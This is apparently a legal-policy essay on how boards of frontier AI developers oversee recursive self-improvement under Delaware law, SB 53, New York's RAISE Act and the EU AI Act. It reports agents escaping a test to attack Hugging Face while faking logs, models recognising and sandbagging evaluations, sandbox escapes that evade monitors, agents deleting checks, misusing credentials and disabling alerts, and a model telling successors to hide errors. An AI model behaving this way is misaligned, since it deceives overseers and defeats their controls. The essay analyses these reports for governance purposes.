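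In other documents, or anywhere else, a developer still may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it acts reasonably and in good faith. Corvane could break this rule by telling the public that people approve every change after it had stopped requiring that approval.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. (Stanford Law School's post wrongly says the Office of Emergency Services does this.) In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone is too small to deter a company with that much revenue, so the main risk to directors comes from Delaware law, under which a knowing violation could make them personally liable for the company's losses.

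SB 53 also requires some warnings to reach the board. A large developer must let its safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. A director would find it hard to deny having seen the red flag. But only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are entitled to use this channel. A research engineer who notices a model erasing its logs may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect her.

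### The escape that OpenAI did not have to report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state's first prominent test of this duty came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, testified at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported.

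Most of the definition clearly did not apply, because those parts require death, injury or the kind of catastrophe described above. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to METR's investigation, some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception.

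The statute excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior." KQED reads this as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The exclusion alone therefore probably does not settle the matter, though the state could still conclude that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

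Snow's testimony would help any director accused of knowingly breaking the reporting rule, because the official who helps administer it agreed that no report was due. But California's attorney general is investigating the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### New York's shorter deadline

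New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended Act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models. They must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessments of that use every three months, unless the state agrees to a different schedule.

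A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. A board whose safety committee meets monthly will therefore usually hear about an incident after the regulator does, unless it has arranged for urgent reports. DWT puts the fines at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and can write detailed rules, a power that California did not generally give its own agency. The office could eventually define in much more detail what counts as adequate control of internal models.

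The act is less certain to reach a model that runs only in San Francisco. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the act as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, while DWT describes it as covering developers who make their models available there. On DWT's reading, a company that sells one model in New York might have to report on the internal use of all its models.

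A federal challenge could also overturn both state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so until Congress or a court displaces these laws, directors who knowingly disregard them take the risk described in Massey.

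### The European market

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that European officials can also designate models trained with less computation. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, large enough for the fine itself to matter. The July 2026 amendment postponed the act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

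In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Meta declined to sign. Under the code, developers looking for systemic risks should consider a model's abilities to improve itself and to automate AI research, among others. Signatories also commit to proceed with developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment comes closer than either American statute to forbidding a step in the loop, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

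The act may not cover models that a developer uses only internally. It regulates providers that place models on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble adds that the duties on models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research might rely on both passages. Anthropic would have some difficulty relying on the second, because it has told investors that its use of Claude continuously speeds up the development of the models it sells.

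LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The disclosure was useful to the regulator, but it does not prove that the AI Act required it.

### An accord and an order

Federal policy has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the companies' executives as endorsing a vision that favors self-regulation over government oversight. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and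 hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Missing these deadlines would break a company's promise to the president, but would not by itself be illegal.

The same administration had been much more forceful in June. An executive order that month invited developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

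For those 19 days, Anthropic's directors were not free to weigh compliance against other interests. They could have challenged the order in court, but knowingly defying it would have been disloyal under Massey, whatever they thought of its merits. None of the safety statutes is yet known to have forced a frontier developer to withdraw a model.

A developer ordered to withdraw a model from customers may still be able to use it to build the next one. But export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export, so a future order could in principle apply to a company's own researchers. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework, so directors can do little to prepare.

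### Can breaking a promise be bad faith?

Ignoring a voluntary commitment is not in itself bad faith under the Disney test, because a promise to the White House does not by itself create a duty to stockholders. Stanford Law School treats voluntary standards only as evidence of what a reasonable oversight system looks like. It also argues that failing to report to California under SB 53 would be one fact among several in a Delaware suit and would not automatically establish bad faith.

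A broken promise can still be strong evidence of what the directors knew. Suppose Corvane signs the accord and tells the public that its research program is too risky to run without an outside auditor. Its directors later find the auditor slow, discuss the risk, replace the audit with a larger internal team and announce the change. They have probably made a business judgment, even if an unwise one. Suppose instead that they stop the audit after an alarming draft, seek no other information and leave the promise on the website. The promise is then evidence that they understood the danger, and the draft is a red flag that they chose to ignore. Leaving the promise on the website may also violate SB 53.

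This gives companies some reason to promise less. But a board that avoids commitments so that it has none to break still has the oversight duty, and it loses an easy way to show that it took the risk seriously.

### What the laws leave to the board

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Models used only inside the company | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Covered by the framework and the risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
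| RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Covered, though perhaps not if kept out of New York | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force | Uncertain before a model reaches the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Uncertain until the standards appear | None |

Suppose Corvane's managers want to let models rewrite the training software without human approval. Under the two state laws, the company must check the plan against its published framework and amend the framework if they conflict. It must also follow its own procedure for reviewing safeguards before extensive internal use, and include any assessment of the risk in its next summary to each state. It can then go ahead. Neither law requires a human to approve the changes, limits how much of the work AI may lead, or lets an official block the plan.

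The legislatures chose this approach. The New York State Senate's text states an intent "to create more transparency" and acknowledges that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. SB 53 contains nearly the same passage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against fixing a particular test or waiting period in a statute. It is weaker against a simple requirement that a person approve changes to the training software, because that rule would not go out of date as quickly.

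California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required a shutdown capability and yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Illinois has since passed what KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls the first American law to require outside safety auditors. California's scheme for independent verification, which starts in January 2027, is voluntary, according to the California State Senate.

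Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed going further. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, describes the proposals each company sent Newsom in October. Anthropic's proposal would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI's would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises, which might mean stopping a training run or cutting off an agent's network access.

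Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that on 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), also concludes that the state still has to respond to recursive self-improvement. If California adopted Anthropic's proposal, a judge could halt a company's self-improvement loop over its board's objections. For now, the directors of an American developer can usually decide whether the next round of self-improvement goes ahead, unless a federal order overrides them.

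## What can a board know about systems that change faster than it meets?

When directors decide whether to allow the next round of self-improvement, the duty of care requires them to be informed. They do not have to inspect the models themselves, because Delaware law lets them rely on officers, committees and experts they have good reason to trust. That trust is harder to justify at a frontier developer, where AI systems do part of the safety work and models may detect when they are being tested. A report can also be out of date before the directors meet.

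### Relying on people who know more

Section 141(e) lets directors rely on the company's own records, reports from board committees, and advice from officers and outside experts. It protects them even if the material turns out to be wrong, so Corvane's directors don't have to find safety-test flaws that their head of safety missed.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an earlier round of the Disney litigation, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways a stockholder could defeat this protection when directors claim to have relied on an expert. The stockholder could prove that the directors did not rely on the expert or did not do so in good faith, that the company chose the expert carelessly, or that the question was outside the expert's field. The stockholder could also prove that the board overlooked something so obvious that the oversight was grossly negligent whatever the expert said.

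The board of an AI company could easily consult an expert in the wrong field. A firm that audits Corvane's accounts very well may be unable to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to be able to detect when a test is failing, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. A board could reasonably require the same of its own advisers.

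Section 141(e) refers to advice from a "person", which an AI model presumably isn't, so it probably doesn't protect a director who asks Claude whether the next model is safe and votes based on the answer. She probably is protected if the head of safety checks Claude's analysis and presents it as his own report, because she is then relying on an officer. No court is known to have decided either point, but a board would be wise to have a named person take responsibility for every AI-written report.

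### A model's ten weeks

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, 69 days later. Suppose a board meets every 91 days and the release dates have nothing to do with its calendar. The chance that no meeting falls within those 69 days is

(91 − 69) / 91 ≈ 24 percent.

So about a quarter of the time, such a board would never meet while the model was the company's newest. The models that matter most for the self-improvement loop are also ahead of the ones on sale. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* points out that METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research concerned a later internal model.

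Risk assessments change quickly too. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A director who relied on the older assessment in October would have been using one that Anthropic had already dropped.

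More meetings would help a little, but a board can also make its approvals expire. Corvane's directors could approve a level of automation for one named model, so that the approval lapses when staff switch to the next one. Managers would then have to come back with new evidence, and the directors could decide by video call within days.

### Models that notice the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass such an evaluation without being safe.

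The 96 percent figure is easy to overread because it counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it was convinced or behaved differently as a result. It comes from a single test of one model. A model might also wonder about tests during real work, so the figure would be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Across six OpenAI models, references to a test appeared in the reasoning in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

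Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that guessed the test's purpose correctly respected the warnings 61 percent of the time. Those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions, and so had some reason to ignore the warnings, respected them only 23 percent of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, their results suggest that test awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a director can't correct for it by marking every score down.

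Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to find cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice, which is closer to what a board needs. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. The complaint is fair, because without an estimate directors know that their evidence is distorted but not in which direction.

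Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. A director who knows this can still rely on test results in good faith, but she should ask what the model has done in real internal use, where there are fewer signs of a test. If she relies on a test she knows is worthless when she votes, section 141(e) is unlikely to protect her.

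### When AI watches AI

Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In one AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex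 actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

Reading the model's reasoning would also help, but models increasingly do hard tasks without writing their reasoning down. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take the student about six minutes.

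AI auditors are still useful. OpenAI's have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and making up records. The company has also described an agent that switched off security alerts without anyone intending to deceive. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat program, and it treated the alerts as messages.

Pierluigi Matera, the law professor who described second-order red flags, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI leaves the legal standard for oversight alone but changes the evidence. An AI monitor determines which risks people see, so a warning may be missing because the monitor failed to detect the risk. Directors must know where the company uses such systems and make a good-faith effort to have someone test them, but they need not understand how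 the systems work.

Matera wants a manager responsible for each system, regular reports, periodic reviews and a way to escalate problems. The minutes of those reviews become the directors' main proof of good faith, though Matera notes that the extra records could help either side in court. His account fits the Delaware cases well, but it also shows how little they require, since a board that dutifully reviewed a poor monitor every quarter would almost certainly win.

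Geneviève Helleringer and Florian Möslein would ask for more. Their proposal is part of a debate about an "AI judgment rule", some lawyers' term for a version of the business judgment rule that covers decisions made with AI. The business judgment rule protects directors who have considered the material information reasonably available to them. If a monitor can read a million lines of logs overnight, information that was once out of reach becomes reasonably available, and a board that never asks for it may not count as informed.

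The idea is more plausible at a frontier developer than at most companies, because these tools are already common there. But a stockholder would have to show gross negligence, and even then an exculpation clause would protect the directors from damages. The proposal would also fail if boards bought a monitor mainly to prove they had one. AISI's results suggest that a board should ask what a monitor misses before asking whether the law requires one.

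### What a board cannot hand over

James Donald ran DSC Communications, a telephone equipment company. His employment contract let him leave and collect a large payment, as though the company had dismissed him, if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his work. A stockholder argued that the directors had in effect given up their authority, because overruling Donald would cost the company too much.

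In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that directors may not delegate the duties at the heart of managing the company, which section 141(a) gives to the board. But it held that this board had not done so, because the directors could still overrule Donald, the CEO, and deciding how much that freedom was worth was a business judgment. Boards can therefore delegate a great deal, even on terms that make it expensive to take the power back.

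Now suppose Corvane's managers want its current model to approve changes to the software that trains its successor. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so the model could not be a director or sit on a board committee. It could still do work that managers assign, as it does when it writes code. Kahl, in a paper on automated decisions and corporate law, argues that directors may delegate operations but must stay responsible for the standards by which the company sets its priorities and supervises the work.

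Corvane's board could probably approve a limited version. People would write the criteria, the model would apply them to routine changes, engineers would recheck a random sample, and the committee could end the arrangement at any time. A person would still have to approve changes to safety tests or to the monitoring. If the model could also rewrite the criteria, the arrangement would be much harder to defend, because nobody at Corvane would have decided what counts as an acceptable successor.

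A board can also lose its authority in practice while formally keeping it. After six months of changes that no engineer has read, an order to restore human approval might stop all work for most of a year while people learned the code. In *Grimes*, the court accepted that intervening could cost the company money, but it did not have to consider a cost so high that no board would intervene. A stockholder would probably still do better with an oversight claim than an abdication claim, because Delaware courts seldom find that a board has given up its authority to managers.

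The model that approves its successor may also be untrustworthy. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to OpenAI findings reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A model that does this should not approve its successor. A model from another developer might at least have different weaknesses, but Corvane would have to show its most valuable code to a rival's product.

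### Evaluators inside the building

Directors can also look for information that does not come from managers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

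| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Much like an employee's, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential details |
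| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | As agreed with OpenAI | Independent, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Same |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep" access to internal models and systems | Same, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

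Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic also declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI did test the next version.

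METR depends less on the companies than a paid consultant would. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI developers give it free use of their models. It has also published unwelcome findings. After seeing both versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates" how fast the company's research was accelerating, Boston 25 News reported.

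Redactions are a bigger problem for the public than for the board. Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, so Anthropic's directors could read both versions and ask why they differed. OpenAI's directors are in a similar position. In a pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system last summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public only a broad summary. OpenAI has since told the reviewers that it patched the flaws in its production safeguards. The reviewers have not verified this, but OpenAI's directors could ask someone to check.

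OpenAI's control over whom assessors may talk to should worry directors more. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under another term, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

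Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

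Outside evaluators also rely on AI. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team wrote in its report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Directors who rely on such a report should ask which conclusions a person checked.

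A board can improve these terms without waiting for a regulator. It can instruct managers to let evaluators interview anyone, and it can meet the evaluators without managers present. METR has itself proposed private interviews with staff.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that a manager told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. According to Korbak, the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his post, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning,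 and he believes those warnings were the real reason for his dismissal.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers state in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

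OpenAI gives a very different account. Its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* adds that OpenAI declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

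Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the further breach was. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Most outside commentators sided with the researchers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but they had not seen the evidence.

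The letter was addressed to OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, so the directors know that some staff may now be afraid to speak. Directors can normally rely on managers' account of a dismissal, but here the managers are one side of the dispute. A careful committee would have its own lawyer read the investigation file and interview the three researchers. It is not public whether the committee has done so.

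Even a justified dismissal can keep bad news from the board if colleagues misunderstand the reason for it. Suppose five engineers at Corvane notice that a model is erasing its logs, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of reporting it to the committee. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If a dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because frightened colleagues tend to stay silent together.

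OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing anyone's personnel file by telling staff what they may share with METR and who can approve sharing anything else. Corvane's committee could also count the safety reports it receives each month. If the number drops sharply after a dismissal, the directors should assume that people have stopped reporting problems, unless the directors have evidence that the models have improved.

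## Who can enforce these duties, and what must they prove?

Stockholders are the main enforcers of directors' duties in court, and they usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith to win damages. An employee whose safety warning the directors ignore cannot sue them for breach of duty, except as a stockholder. State attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's charitable mission, investors can sue over false statements about safety, and people injured by a model can sue the company that made it. Nobody is known to have won a judgment against directors over the self-improvement loop.

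### Getting past the board

The board normally decides whether the company sues, so a stockholder who wants to bring a derivative suit must first ask the directors to sue or show that asking would be pointless. Asking is usually a mistake, because the stockholder then concedes that the board can consider the request fairly, and judges generally defer to the board if it refuses.

The Delaware Supreme Court held in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) that asking the board to sue is futile if at least half of the current directors gained a material personal benefit from the misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who meets either of those conditions. That means four of seven directors at Anthropic when every seat is filled, and three of five at Corvane, the hypothetical developer.

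An exculpation clause makes this much harder. When the clause protects directors from damages, they do not face a substantial likelihood of liability, so a stockholder who can show only carelessness will normally lose before trial. If all five of Corvane's directors had agreed not to open alarming test results, the stockholder could go ahead, but she would have to describe that agreement specifically in her complaint, before she had any right to question the directors or search their email.

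She must also have owned shares when the wrong occurred and keep them until the case ends, so a cash takeover of Corvane would normally end her suit. The board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the judge to dismiss it. Delaware judges usually apply a three-year time limit, though they may extend it if the directors hid what they did. A flaw that one model passed on to its successors could take longer than that to cause visible harm.

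Damages depend on the company's own loss. If Corvane's model shuts down a hospital and nobody makes Corvane pay for it, the directors have cost the company little, and the stockholder has little to recover.

### What SB 21 changed

Before suing, stockholders can look for evidence by inspecting company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) describes the bill as partly a response to the idea that companies were leaving the state.

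Stockholders can now generally get formal documents, such as board minutes, the materials that directors received and annual financial statements, but usually not emails. A stockholder investigating Corvane could therefore obtain the minutes of its launch vote, but probably not the emails in which the directors agreed to ignore the tests. A judge can order more if the company kept no minutes, or if the stockholder shows a compelling need and strong evidence that specific additional records are necessary. Training logs that never reached the board would be very hard to get.

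The other main part of SB 21 rewrote section 144, which covers deals in which a director, officer or controlling stockholder has a personal interest. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that if the company follows the statute's approval steps, judges cannot award damages or equitable relief, such as an injunction.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Sam Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. His stake in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI, is worth about $1.7 billion. If informed and disinterested directors approved a Helion contract in good faith, a stockholder could probably recover nothing, even if OpenAI paid too much. This protection covers only transactions, so it would not excuse a board that failed to oversee the self-improvement loop.

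A stockholder challenged SB 21 under Delaware's constitution in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out the two questions in the case: whether the new protections unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, and whether the legislature could apply them to existing claims. Neither question concerned the law's limits on records. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on both points on 27 February 2026. The Court of Chancery can still hear fiduciary claims, as Alston & Bird's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21 Safe Harbor* notes, but it must apply the legislature's rules to them.

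### Two days of trial at Meta

The largest recent oversight claim shows what a stockholder can achieve after clearing these hurdles. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook, now Meta, $5 billion for breaking a 2012 agreement to get users' permission before sharing their data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users. Stockholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers of letting the violations continue, and sought $8 billion, according to NDTV's *Zuckerberg, Ex-Meta Leaders To Pay $190 Million To Settle Shareholder Case*. They also alleged that the board had agreed to the FTC fine to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability.

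The stockholders had collected an unusual amount of evidence. PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures* reports that they obtained more than 1.7 million documents totaling over nine million pages, and that lawyers questioned 27 witnesses under oath. The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was due to last eight days, but the parties settled on the second day.

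The defendants agreed that Meta would receive $190 million, and the board agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. A judge approved the settlement in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay under the settlement, so the directors may have lost little or no money of their own. The $190 million was about 2.4 percent of the $8 billion, and the stockholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of the settlement, or $57 million.

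No judge decided whether Meta's directors had acted in bad faith, so the case is weak evidence about the law. It is better evidence about the economics of such suits. The stockholders had a multibillion-dollar loss and a binding agreement that the company had broken, yet they settled for a small fraction of their claim after about seven years. A stockholder suing over automated research would need a comparable loss to attract lawyers. California's SB 53 could provide the binding rule, as the agreement did in Meta's case, if the directors had knowingly let the company ignore its own safety framework.

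### Two million dollars of Anthropic

Stockholders who claim that the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) failed to balance the three interests must also own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares under Section 367 of the Delaware Code. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's value at its $83 offer price at about $1.1 trillion, so a 2 percent holding would have been worth

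0.02 × $1.1 trillion = $22 billion.

Each co-founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at that price, so not even Dario Amodei could have met a 2 percent threshold alone. Because Anthropic is listed, however, a stockholder needs only

$2,000,000 / $83 ≈ 24,100 shares.

The number of shares needed to sue depends on the share price on the day of the suit. When the stock opened 34 percent higher, about 18,000 shares were enough, which any large pension fund or a well-funded advocacy group could hold. An unlisted PBC is far better protected from such suits. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth close to $200 billion in September, implying a company value of about $770 billion. Until OpenAI lists its shares, its stockholders would therefore need about $15 billion of stock between them to sue.

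Anthropic's low threshold makes it easier for stockholders to sue but does little to help them win. Section 365(b) protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not absurd. Suppose Anthropic's board spent a day considering the risks of more automated research, heard from METR and voted to continue. A fund with 24,100 shares could sue but would almost certainly lose. Even if the fund showed that the board had not balanced the interests at all, section 365(c) would usually prevent damages, so the fund could hope for little more than an order to reconsider. Latsonas (2026) also points out in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's judges have not yet defined what the balance requires.

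A good lawyer would probably bring an oversight claim rather than sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Section 367 covers only balancing suits, so one share is enough to bring an oversight claim. The exculpation clause also does not protect directors who acted in bad faith. The same reasoning suggests one share might be enough to enforce OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety, though OpenAI could reply that the rule is a form of balancing. No court has decided the question.

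### Attorneys general and the charity

Stockholders who want higher returns have little reason to enforce a charitable mission. Its intended beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, and ordinary donors generally cannot sue to enforce it. State attorneys general are mostly responsible for enforcement. They can investigate a charity and ask a court to stop it from departing from its purpose or to recover misused assets.

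The attorneys general of Delaware and California are much better placed than any stockholder to enforce these duties. They can sue without owning shares or showing a financial loss, and no board can block their suit. They used their supervision of the OpenAI Foundation to obtain the conditions of the 2025 restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom."

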